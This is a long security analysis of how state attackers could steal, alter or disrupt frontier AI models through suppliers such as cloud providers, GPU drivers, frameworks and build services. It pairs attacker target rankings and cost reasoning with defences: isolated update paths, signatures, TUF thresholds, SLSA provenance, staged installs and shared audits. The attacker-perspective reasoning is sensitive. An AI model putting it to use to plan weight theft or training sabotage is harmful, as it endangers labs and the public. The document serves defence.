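A state attacker trying to steal model weights would target the cloud control plane first, because an intruder there might copy stored checkpoints without facing the limits a lab puts on traffic from its training machines. A malicious driver or framework could also read the weights, but it would still have to get them past those limits. The cloud would rank lower if the lab encrypted its checkpoints with keys the provider never holds.

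A framework gives an attacker the best access for altering a model because it computes the weight updates and tracks which weights are which. GPU software still scores one point higher overall because more labs use it and it is harder to inspect.

A state attacker seeking disruption would target GPU software first, mainly because staff might have to repair damaged firmware by hand. A cloud provider could probably restore service faster, unless the intruder had also deleted checkpoints or encryption keys.

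The scores are too rough for a gap of one or two points to mean much. Adding them, as CARVER does, can also hide an attack's fatal weakness behind high scores on other criteria. For example, developer packages score 16 points for theft even though they mostly run on laptops and build machines, not on the machines that store model weights.

### How a smaller budget changes the order

A state running an ordinary OC4 operation, with up to $10 million and a year to spend, would care much more about how easy the supplier is to compromise. The next table uses the same scores but triples the weight on ease.

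| Aim | Order when ease counts once | Order when ease counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Cloud 26, GPU software 24, Linux 23, framework 21, build service 20, package 16 | Cloud 30, Linux 29, build service 28, framework 27, GPU software and package 26 |
| Alteration | GPU software 24, framework 23, cloud and build service 22, Linux 21, package 18 | Build service 30, framework 29, package 28, Linux 27, GPU software and cloud 26 |
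| Disruption | GPU software 26, Linux 25, cloud 24, build service 20, framework 19, package 16 | Linux 31, GPU software, cloud and build service 28, package 26, framework 25 |

GPU software drops from second to tied for last for theft, and from first to tied for last for alteration. The cloud control plane still ranks first for theft, but by only one point. A lab preparing for OC4 operations should therefore worry more about its build services than about a malicious GPU driver, while a lab aiming for SL5 has to take both seriously.

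Access that a state already has can change the order just as much. If a state had already been inside NVIDIA for years, GPU software would score 5 for ease instead of 1. With ease counted once, GPU software would then have 28 points for theft and rank above the cloud.

### What states have chosen so far

States have attacked software suppliers many times. *Survey of Supply Chain Attacks* (Schneier, 2020) cites a report by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that counted at least 27 such attacks. The countries responsible included Russia, China, North Korea, Iran, India, Egypt, Vietnam and the United States. *Breaking Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) raised the count to at least 32 state attacks out of 117 over a decade. About a quarter of the 117 hit software updates, and nearly as many hit app stores and developer tools. Those shares include attacks by criminals, so they are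 only a rough guide to what states prefer.

The Russian cases show a clearer pattern. According to the Atlantic Council's *Deep impact*, four of the five attacks attributed to Russia began when the attackers used an account with editing rights to put harmful code into another company's program. One was NotPetya in 2017, among the most destructive software supply-chain attacks to date. The attackers spread it by several methods, including hijacked updates and a worm (code that copies itself from machine to machine).

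More recent cases also fit a preference among state attackers for targets that are easy to reach. The attackers who compromised Axios, whom Google and AWS tied to North Korea, did so by deceiving one maintainer. Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, used a stolen Microsoft key to read cloud email. No state is publicly known to have released a malicious GPU driver.

Publicly known attacks therefore roughly match the ranking that gives extra weight to ease, except that many of them targeted developer packages. But these attackers were trying to read email, steal money or cause damage, and none of these cases is known to have involved model weights. States that wanted weights might choose differently, since a package that infects thousands of laptops works well for stealing cryptocurrency but poorly for copying a frontier model.

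Publicly known cases are also a biased sample because the attacks that are hardest to detect are the least likely to become public. Suppose states carried out 20 attacks through developer packages and 20 through GPU software, and the public learned of 18 package attacks and 2 GPU attacks because defenders missed the rest. States would seem to use packages nine times as often as GPU software.

RAND warns that most of the intruders it classes as advanced persistent threats, a group that includes state hackers, stay undetected for years. Even when an intrusion is discovered, investigators may not be able to name the state behind it, so a count of "at least 32" could be far too low. The Atlantic Council's 2023 update, which contains 168 attacks by states and others, also predates the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack.

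### Would a state need a supplier at all?

A state may have no reason to attack a large supplier if it can bribe an employee, trick one into giving up a password or find an exposed key. RAND's scores support this objection. Social engineering and exposed credentials both score 5 for OC4, the same as the two main kinds of supply-chain attack, and the experts agreed more closely about the first two. Much weaker attackers can also use these methods, which suggests that they cost less.

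The labs' defences may not force a state to try anything harder than attacking them directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5. RAND (2024) judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

The costs can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose a direct operation against one lab costs $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of obtaining the weights. The expected cost per successful theft is:

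$10 million ÷ 0.2 = $50 million

A supplier attack that yielded two labs' weights on average would have to cost less than $100 million to be better value than attacking labs directly. An operation costing the full $1 billion would be much worse value, since the same money would pay for 100 direct attempts. These inputs are assumptions, but they show why a state would need a good reason to start with NVIDIA.

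One such reason is better security at the labs. If a lab's defences cut the success rate of direct operations from 20 percent to 2 percent, the cost per theft rises to $500 million, and a supplier attack that yields two labs' weights is worth up to $1 billion. *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, published by the US intelligence office ODNI, explains that better security on most networks has made suppliers more attractive targets, because many channels for developing and distributing software remain poorly protected. Some defences, such as limits on outgoing traffic, make both kinds of attack harder, so the shift towards suppliers would be smaller than this calculation implies.

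Isolation has a similar effect, because it makes stolen passwords much less useful. RAND's score for gaining digital access to an isolated network is only 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. Software updates still have to enter an isolated cluster, so they become one of the few routes left to an attacker.

A supplier attack can also be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to AI. A state that compromises a common Linux component can use it against governments, banks and armies as well as AI labs. It might carry out the attack to reach those other targets and then use it against a lab with little extra effort.

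The easier routes, recruiting insiders and stealing logins, suit some aims better than others. They are clearly better than attacking a supplier for stealing research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that employees can even give these away by accident at conferences or social events. An insider would also be well placed to alter a model, because a researcher already knows the training code and has a legitimate reason to change it. Attacking a supplier makes most sense when a state wants to disrupt many labs at once, since it would otherwise need an agent or a stolen login at each one.

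Contractors would probably fall somewhere in the middle of a state attacker's list. They rarely hold a lab's weights, and RAND scored attacks through vendors with access to a company's information at 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, lower than attacks through the suppliers of the company's equipment and code.

A state can also use the cheap methods on the supplier. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* found that 181 of 461 supply-chain incidents, or about 39 percent, involved stolen credentials or other identity abuse. Rubrik sells security products, and its count covers criminals as well as states, but the finding agrees with how the attackers got into Axios. Bribing an engineer at a supplier could open a route to several labs for roughly the price of bribing an engineer at one lab. Labs can vet their own staff but have much less say over a supplier's. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues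 calls for also screening outside developers who work on critical components.

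## How can a lab control the updates that enter a high-security cluster?

A lab can bring every update into an isolated cluster through one controlled path. Staff check the file, hold it for a while, test it, and copy it over a link that carries data only inwards. These steps will probably stop a tampered file or a malicious release that outsiders discover within days, but probably not well-hidden malicious code in a driver that NVIDIA itself built and signed. Holding updates back also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, though this matters much less on an isolated cluster than on a laptop.

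### The path of one driver update

NVIDIA's GPU Operator normally downloads container images and operating-system packages from the internet. For clusters without internet access, NVIDIA says customers may need a local image registry, a local package repository, or both. It also offers precompiled driver containers, which make the package repository unnecessary. For DGX servers, NVIDIA's *Installing on “Air-Gapped” Systems* leaves customers to work out how to copy the company's repository, while *Installing with Local Repositories* describes a ready-made alternative that they can install without a network. For the open-source cluster manager xCAT, *CUDA repository setup* tells administrators to copy NVIDIA's repository to a management machine.

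Such an internal copy is called an offline mirror. It gets the driver to the machines, but the lab still has to decide whether to trust the driver. A careful lab might take a new driver through these steps.

| Step | What it can catch or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the driver on a separate internet-connected machine | Malware spreading from the download to other systems | Anything wrong with the driver itself |
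| Check its signature and hash | A file that someone changed after NVIDIA signed it | Harmful code that NVIDIA signed |
| Record its provenance | A file from the wrong source | A hijacked genuine build system |
| Scan it | Known malware and known flaws | New code written to avoid scanners |
| Rebuild the open parts | A compiled file that doesn't match its source | Harmful source code, and all the closed parts |
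| Test it on a sacrificial machine | Crashes, wrong results, unexpected connections | Code that waits for a date or a particular target |
| Have two people approve it | One dishonest or deceived employee | Two stolen accounts |
| Copy it over a one-way link | Data leaving by the same route | Harmful code travelling inwards |
| Install it from the mirror in stages | A fault that appears quickly | Code that activates after the last stage |
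| Watch the machines | Visible changes in behaviour | Small errors in arithmetic |
| Roll back if necessary | Continued use of a bad driver | Data already stolen, or damaged firmware |

### Hashes, keys and thresholds

Once the lab has pinned a driver to an exact hash, its machines can reject any other file, including a malicious driver that an attacker later puts on NVIDIA's server. But if the driver was already malicious when the lab pinned it, its hash will still match.

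The lab should get the hash or key separately from the driver. In xCAT's instructions for Ubuntu, the administrator installs a package containing a local copy of NVIDIA's driver repository, then copies the key for checking that repository from the package's own directory. An attacker who replaced the whole package could include a matching key. A lab can avoid this by getting NVIDIA's key once through another channel and comparing every later copy with it.

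A valid signature proves little if an intruder has stolen NVIDIA's key or entered its build system.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems, makes stolen keys less useful by dividing authority among several of them. Some keys approve files, others confirm which list of approved files is the latest, and root keys determine which of the other keys count. A role can require a threshold of signatures, such as any three out of five. If a thief has an independent 0.1 chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least three is:

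10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

With a single key, the thief's chance would be 0.1. TUF's signed lists also expire, so an attacker can't hide a security fix indefinitely by showing machines an old list.

A lab can use TUF on its own mirror, whether or not NVIDIA uses it. Five employees could each keep a key on a separate device, and the cluster would accept a driver only if at least three of them had signed it. This protects against the theft of one or two keys, but not against a malicious driver that the signers believe is genuine.

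### Provenance and the SLSA levels

SLSA defines three levels of build system, according to how far customers can trust the provenance records it produces.

| Level | What it requires | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of the source and build process | Using the wrong source or build steps by mistake |
| Build L2 | The build service creates and signs the record | Forging the record from inside a build |
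| Build L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and from its signing keys | Altering another build, stealing the keys or poisoning a shared cache |

A customer has to compare the provenance record with the expected repository, branch, build steps and settings. If an attacker used the proper build service to compile their own altered copy of the code, the record would be accurate, and only this comparison would reveal the problem. The comparison does not help when an attacker hijacks the genuine pipeline, as in the TanStack attack, which produced valid attestations. SLSA also cannot protect customers from a supplier that deliberately ships harmful code, so they have to judge for themselves whether to trust the supplier.

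If a supplier publishes no provenance, the lab can record the download address, date, hash and signing key itself. These records will show which machines received an NVIDIA driver, for example, though not how NVIDIA built it. The lab would urgently need that list of machines if NVIDIA announced a breach.

### What a lab can rebuild

If several organisations compare hashes from reproducible builds, an attacker has to compromise all of them to tamper with the compiled file unnoticed. Many programs need changes before their builds are reproducible, because build tools often write the time or a folder name into the file.

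A lab can compile NVIDIA's open kernel driver, but not the closed-source user-space driver or firmware. Even with the firmware's source code, a lab could not run its own version on a GPU that accepts only NVIDIA-signed firmware.

Customers can still check whether they all received the same closed-source file. If NVIDIA publishes one driver for everybody, five labs that download it should get the same hash. A different hash at one lab would suggest that an attacker had prepared a version for that lab alone. SLSA gives an example of such an attack on source code, in which an employee of a hosting service sends altered code to one customer and the normal version to everyone else. Comparing hashes would not reveal harmful code that every customer received.

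### Scanning, testing and approval

Automated scanners work fairly well on open-source packages. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages from PyPI, in which a scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms a day. In a second trial, on 1,596 packages used at a large software company, a more sensitive setting raised about 1.2 false alarms a day, which a security team could easily check by hand.

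Much of the malware on public registries is easier to find than a state's would be. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94 percent of the malicious packages it found ran harmful code during installation, which is a natural place to look. Code hidden in a closed driver and set to start only on a lab's machines would be much harder to recognise.

The same researchers found more than 4,500 malicious packages in major mirrors of PyPI. A mirror that copies everything may keep a package after the registry has removed it. A lab should therefore copy only what it has approved, and check regularly whether suppliers have withdrawn any of it.

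After scanning the driver, staff install it on a sacrificial machine that holds no weights or useful keys and that they can wipe afterwards. They can look for crashes, unexpected network connections and calculations whose results differ from the old driver's. Harmful code may run only after a certain date or on real training machines, so staff can also set the clock forward and imitate those machines' names and settings, though they can't test every possible trigger.

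Two people should then examine the evidence independently and approve the driver from separate devices. In LiteLLM's October release, the attacker gave both approvals with stolen tokens. A second check at the cluster itself is useful. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and signed code to run beside the weights.

### Crossing the link and installing in stages

A one-way link, or data diode, physically restricts data to one direction. It can be a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Because the receiving side can't request missing data, the sender usually transmits redundant data, and the lab checks the hash again on arrival. A malicious driver can't send weights out through a one-way update path, though it might still send them through another connection, such as the one that carries research results.

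Machines in the cluster should install updates only from the mirror, and in stages. With 10,000 machines, the lab might update 10, then 100, then 1,000, and then the rest, watching each group for a day before moving to the next. A driver that crashes machines immediately would then affect only 10 of them, but one set to crash them on a later date could pass every stage. A single training job can occupy much of a cluster for weeks, so the lab might have to install updates between runs.

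The lab should keep the previous driver in the mirror and practise reinstalling it. Firmware can be harder to roll back, since some manufacturers block older versions to stop attackers from bringing back fixed flaws.

### The update that customers could not stage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how staging can fail even for careful customers. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program with a component in the Windows kernel. Customers could choose the newest version of the sensor or either of the two before it, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). But CrowdStrike also sent out small files called Rapid Response Content, which defined the suspicious behaviour the sensor looked for, and the version setting did not apply to these files.

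CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of content, added in February 2024, that had 21 fields although the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because the tests and the first content files accepted anything in the last field. A file released on 19 July was the first to require a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new files had approved this one because it was also built for 21 values.

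CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. It had reached machines running any sensor version released since February, so a customer who stayed two versions behind could easily have been affected. CrowdStrike described the file as configuration data, not code, but this made little difference to customers because privileged code read the file and crashed.

CrowdStrike had planned a staged process for sensor releases but had not applied it to this content. It later added staged releases for the content and let customers control when and where to install it.

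A supplier can't push a file directly into an isolated cluster. The danger is that staff approve detection rules, settings or licence files without proper checks because they don't look like software. A lab therefore has to list every kind of file that can change how a product behaves and put them all through the same checks. For example, a driver package may contain new GPU firmware, which also needs testing.

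### How long do malicious releases stay up?

A release-age delay would have stopped several recent attacks easily. The table uses incidents with a known period between publication and discovery or removal.

| Malicious release | Time until discovery or removal | Would 3 days have helped? | Would 30 days have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 2026 | About 20 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1¾ hours on PyPI | Yes | Yes |
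| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 2½ hours | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| xz 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days | No | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | More than 8 months | No | No |
| A PyPI package that stole Amazon credentials | About 3⅔ years | No | No |

The last case, from *CHASE* (2026), is a package that appeared in March 2021 and had been downloaded 37,100 times when it was discovered in November 2024. These cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that delaying updates by a few days is enough against hurried attacks, while even a month may be too short against careful ones. A 30-day delay would have let in the first xz backdoor four days before it was discovered.

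Willison (2025) summarises a similar argument by the developer William Woodruff, that attackers usually have only a few hours before someone discovers a compromised package. Willison (2026) reports that several installers, including pip, uv and npm, now have a setting that delays installing new releases. Some also let users exempt packages they trust, which is risky because attackers prefer to compromise trusted packages.

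*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135 had adopted its cooldown delay by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice, at 64 percent of the general delays. One project had mistyped the setting, so it delayed nothing. The study did not measure how many attacks the delays prevented. A lab also has to check that the setting has reached every machine, as OpenAI's unfinished rollout showed.

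Delaying an update helps only if someone examines the release in the meantime. Outsiders can read an open-source package, but few can inspect a closed GPU driver. A patient attacker can also program malicious code to stay dormant for longer than the lab waits. *M-Trends 2026* reports that espionage intrusions lasted a median of 122 days before detection in the security company Mandiant's 2025 investigations (Kutscher, 2026). A 30-day delay would probably not deter an attacker willing to wait that long. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* rightly notes that waiting can't show that a release is safe, though Sonatype sells a product for checking releases.

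### Do delays work only if others go first?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait before installing new releases rely on others to install them first, get hacked and so serve as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". It adds that if everyone waited a week, they would just discover the attack a week later.

Waiting to install an update protects a lab partly because other customers install it first and may discover malware in it. The March attack on LiteLLM came to light because malware crashed a victim's machine. But security companies also scan new packages that they don't use themselves, and a researcher at one of them reported LiteLLM's October release 26 minutes after it reached PyPI. If every customer waited, these companies could still find malware, and it would have fewer victims in the meantime.

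The objection is stronger for data-centre drivers, because scanning a closed-source driver may reveal little and malicious code aimed at AI labs may stay inactive everywhere else. If every lab waits for the others, the delay may end before anyone has tested the driver on the kind of machine the attacker is targeting. A lab can avoid free-riding by installing each release on a sacrificial machine the day it comes out and telling the supplier and other labs what it finds.

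### What late patching costs

Estimates of how fast attackers exploit new flaws differ widely. Kutscher gives a mean of minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before a patch was available. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. A few flaws exploited long before the patch can pull a mean below zero without moving a median much. The figures also come from different sets of flaws. Both cover only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small minority. New additions to the list of exploited flaws equalled about 1.4 percent of the flaws published in the first half of 2026.

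AI is making flaws easier to find. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes an October test in which OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws. For 948 of them, the agents wrote working attacks that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each attack cost about $1,280, so an OC4 operation's $10 million budget would pay for roughly 7,800 at that rate. The agents also wrote fixes, which people reviewed before reporting the flaws to the maintainers.

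The number of published flaws also rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported by The Hacker News. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

A patch can help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reported in November that Google had found an AI system designed to turn patches into exploits automatically. Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched may also give less protection than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about.

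So far, known attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries. Garrity counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same number as in earlier periods. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers had exploited only 14. But these figures end in June, before OpenAI's test, and a state's use of a flaw inside a private network might never appear in them.

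Most flaws are also old by the time anyone publishes them. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable version of a JavaScript package and publication of the flaw. Another 30 days after publication adds little to the flaw's age, but many more attackers know about it during that time.

### A 3-day delay against a 30-day delay

VulnCheck's data give a rough idea of what a longer delay costs. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 exploited flaws. Attackers had exploited 116 of them by the day of publication, and another 75 within the following month. If a fix is available on publication day and those 75 are spread evenly over 31 days, the share that attackers exploit before the lab installs the fix is:

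3-day delay: (116 + 75 × 3/31) ÷ 495 ≈ 0.25

30-day delay: (116 + 75 × 30/31) ÷ 495 ≈ 0.38

The longer delay therefore adds about 13 percentage points to the share of exploited flaws that the lab is exposed to. The figure for GPU software could be quite different, since a third of the exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites.

To compare this with the risk of a malicious release, suppose that one update in 1,000 is malicious, and that 30 percent of malicious releases are still undetected after 3 days and 20 percent after 30 days. Suppose also that 1.4 percent of updates fix a flaw that attackers exploit somewhere, and that attackers can reach half of those flaws on an internet-connected machine but one in 100 on an isolated cluster. Apart from the exploitation figures, these numbers are illustrative.

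| Expected compromises per 100,000 updates | Malicious release | Unpatched flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected machine, 3 days | 30 | 175 | 205 |
| Connected machine, 30 days | 20 | 266 | 286 |
| Isolated cluster, 3 days | 30 | 3.5 | 33.5 |
| Isolated cluster, 30 days | 20 | 5.3 | 25.3 |

The shorter delay is better for the connected machine and the longer one for the isolated cluster. With these inputs, the two delays are equally good when attackers can reach about 5 percent of the exploited flaws. Attackers may well be able to reach more than that if a lab lets its models run their own code in the cluster or has many connections across the cluster's boundary, so such a lab should patch faster.

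### Routine and emergency tracks

A lab could hold routine updates for about 30 days while staff carry out all the checks. For urgent fixes, it could drop the waiting period but keep the signature check, the test machine and the two approvals. It could then install an urgent fix within a day or two, starting with the machines most exposed to attack.

In June, CISA (2026) similarly gave US federal agencies less time to fix dangerous flaws than other flaws. According to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, agencies have three days if the machine is exposed to the internet and attackers are already using the flaw, can automate the attack, and can take control of the system through it. They have two weeks or two months for lower-risk flaws.

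An isolated cluster would never meet the first condition, and a state's secret attacks would not appear in a public list of exploited flaws. For its own emergency track, a lab should instead ask whether code in a training job could use the flaw to take over the host, and whether the flaw affects the link, login servers or other equipment that guards the boundary. A flaw in that equipment is more urgent than one in a tool that only administrators inside the cluster can reach.

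The emergency track is also an obvious target, because an attacker could present a malicious release as an urgent fix. A fake update fooled the maintainer of Axios in much the same way. A lab can often avoid rushing in a new release by disabling the vulnerable feature, as customers could with the NVIDIA toolkit flaw of 2025. With open-source software, its engineers can copy just the fix into the version they have already approved, which leaves far less code to review. They can't do this with NVIDIA's closed driver code, so if it has an urgent flaw, the lab may have to choose between a new driver it has barely examined and an old one it knows to be vulnerable.

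## What can suppliers, standards bodies and governments do that one lab cannot?

One lab can check, delay and test what its suppliers send, but it can't read the source code of NVIDIA's closed-source driver, vet the technicians in Amazon's data centres or maintain all of Linux. The main security documents for AI labs call for much more trustworthy suppliers, but none binds a private lab. Shared reviewers, shared audits and machine-checked proofs are probably the most practical collective measures, because a few labs could pay for them without waiting for new chips or laws. Only governments can do work that needs secret intelligence or legal powers.

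### What the documents ask of suppliers

In RAND's 2024 benchmarks, supply-chain requirements get stricter at each security level (SL). At SL1, a lab checks the reputation of important software before adopting it, and at SL2 its security team reviews every new supplier. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the lab. SL4 adds SLSA Level 3, the strictest grade for build systems, for all software, and source-code audits for hardware. At SL5, software and hardware should come only from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source.

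Each level includes the ones below it, so under the SL3 rule a lab aiming for SL5 would need NVIDIA, its cloud provider and anyone else whose code runs beside the weights to reach roughly SL5 too. Read strictly, the SL5 rule would also exclude Linux, because no buyer has vetted its thousands of contributors. RAND offers the benchmarks as a rough guide, not a standard. Its experts disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

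The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes that a lab write security features into its purchase contracts for AI chips, test a sample before accepting delivery, and make suppliers pass the same terms on to their own suppliers. The tests would check, for example, that the host computer can't read protected GPU memory. A lab has to raise these demands while the chipmaker is still designing the chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short because they rely on the computer's main processor to help isolate memory and verify code, which the draft requires the GPU to do itself.

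The draft also requires chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. That stops an intruder on the host from installing altered firmware, but it makes the manufacturer's signing key even more valuable to a state.

NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies in eight countries released jointly in March 2026, advises any organisation that builds or buys AI to use signed drivers and firmware, separate management networks, and contracts that give customers audit rights. It also calls for suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them. A frontier lab might win such terms from a cloud provider that wants its business, but most customers could not get them.

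*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, describes the hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured. It ranks firmware attacks among the most serious threats to AI data centres. But it leaves the supply chain to a separate project, so it sets no requirements for suppliers.

| Document | Binding on a private lab? | GPU software | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
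| RAND's security levels | No | Under general rules for software and hardware | Yes, with AWS GovCloud as an example at SL3 |
| SL5 draft standard | No | Firmware and all code that runs on the chip | Through rules for buildings, staff and networks |
| Eight-country guidance | No | Drivers and firmware, with no vendor named | As third-party services, with no vendor named |
| SP 800-239 draft | No | CUDA and AMD's ROCm, by name | Discusses shared data centres |

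Voluntary documents can become mandatory. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that US federal contracts already require companies to follow earlier NIST publications, and SP 800-239 could become a contract requirement too.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires suppliers that sell software or hardware in the EU to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, generally within 24 hours, starting in September 2026. It covers products such as drivers more clearly than it covers cloud services.

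The Foundation for American Innovation found gaps in the most widely used standards, which were written for ordinary data centres. Those standards rely on inspecting traffic at fixed points, but the networks between AI chips have no such points and carry too much data for the usual monitoring. The standards also lack common terms for incidents such as a poisoned training run. Labs therefore invent their own controls, and outsiders have no consistent way to judge them. The foundation suggested adapting NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and Thiergart and colleagues built their draft that way. The foundation's analysis covered only sites with one owner and one tenant, so the gaps at a shared cloud may well be larger.

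### What the labs have promised

As far as is publicly known, no frontier lab has said it meets SL4 or SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology expects labs to automate AI research before they reach SL5 if current trends continue.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* criticised the safety frameworks that labs used in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. But DeepMind's framework recommended higher levels, up to SL4, for models that automate AI research.

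The security measures Anthropic activated in May 2025 were meant to stop criminals and many other attackers, but its policy explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company with novel methods. The policy did require Anthropic to document how its models would stay protected in a partner's environment, such as a cloud. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. As an example of what one company can't do alone, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community.

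Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows some interest in the goal. But the draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, and taking part does not commit their companies to anything.

### Source access, audits and joint buying

NVIDIA could let labs, or a third party they trust, read the source code of its closed-source driver and firmware. A weaker version is escrow, in which a third party stores the code and releases it if the supplier goes out of business or stops supporting the product. Escrow would help a lab keep old chips running, but it would not reveal a backdoor unless someone examined the stored copy.

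Britain's experience with Huawei shows how hard such an inspection can be. From 2010, a Huawei-funded centre examined the code in the company's equipment for British telephone networks. In 2019 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance about the equipment, partly because the inspectors still couldn't show that the code they had read was the code running in the networks. A similar scheme for NVIDIA would need reproducible builds so that inspectors could check this.

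Shared audits would save repeated work. If five labs each audited the same six suppliers, they would need 30 audits. A joint programme would need only six, and on the same total budget could spend five times as much on each. The extra money could fund practical testing, which NCC Group's review of AWS's Nitro System lacked. A supplier might also find one thorough audit less burdensome than five superficial ones. But all five labs would miss whatever the shared auditor missed.

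Official inquiries can get more information from a supplier than its customers can. Microsoft corrected its explanation of the 2023 key theft only after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. However, the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so labs can't count on such an inquiry after the next breach.

Joint buying requirements could give labs influence over chip design that none of them has alone. They could negotiate through the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. The group has already published guidance, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). But the labs compete for scarce chips, so if four of them refused to buy a GPU without a certain protection, a fifth could buy their share. The labs would also have to keep prices out of the discussions to avoid breaking competition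 law.

### Incident reports and paid reviewers

Incident sharing helps most when an attacker goes after labs one at a time, because a warning from the first victim can protect the others. CircleCI warned all its customers 13 days after the theft, and a contract could require a supplier to warn its customers much sooner. But a supplier can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and in all five build-service breaches described earlier, an outsider noticed first. Labs may also be reluctant to tell competitors about their own failures.

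Reports of unfixed flaws are useful to attackers. RAND describes a Chinese law under which the state learns of new flaws before the product's maker, and expects the Chinese government to have access to most flaws reported from China before anyone fixes them. Any group through which AI labs share security information would be an obvious target for spies, so it should probably circulate fixes and signs of intrusion widely but limit the details of unfixed flaws to very few people.

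Paying people to review open-source code is cheap by the labs' standards. Suppose they funded two independent reviewers at $200,000 a year for each of the 48 projects in Cesarano and Monperrus's stack:

48 × 2 × $200,000 = $19.2 million a year

That is about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic alone spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Choosing where to send the reviewers is harder, because those 48 projects depend on more than 11,000 other packages. A list of important projects can easily leave out small components like XZ Utils. New reviewers also need time to learn the code, and the volunteers who run a project have to want their help.

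### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof shows that a program has a stated property, and a small checking program verifies every step. Only one organisation has to produce the proof, and everyone else can check it without trusting its author. Such proofs have taken too much work to be practical for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 20 person-years.

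At $200,000 per person per year, that comes to about $4 million, a cost that a few labs could easily split for a small component they all run. AWS has already produced proofs about the small part of its Nitro hypervisor that isolates virtual machines from each other. AI tools that write proofs could make the work cheaper.

Each proof covers only the specific property being proved. For example, a proof that a library can't crash with a memory error when used on a single thread would not cover training software, which runs several threads at once. Even a library with no memory errors could still send passwords to an attacker.

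Proofs protect much better against shared flaws than against malicious releases. A proof about the readable source in XZ Utils' public repository would not have covered the altered script in its release archive. Each new version also needs a new proof, and somebody has to confirm that the compiled file matches the source. Outsiders can't easily prove much about NVIDIA's closed-source driver, but NVIDIA could write proofs itself and let an auditor check them. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines and would take far more work to verify than seL4, so labs might start with the parts that separate containers from the host.

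### The case for government help

Nevo argues that labs left to themselves will spend too little on security because a lab bears only part of the harm from an attack. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a war, the lab's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A lab that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't. The same reasoning applies to suppliers. If a malicious driver exposed several labs' models, NVIDIA would lose only a small fraction of what a country might lose.

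Governments also have information and powers that companies lack. An intelligence agency may know that a rival state has people inside a particular supplier. Thiergart and colleagues note that the US Trusted Foundry programme, which approves chipmakers for sensitive work, is closed to private companies unless they are working under a government contract. Private background checks are more limited than official ones.

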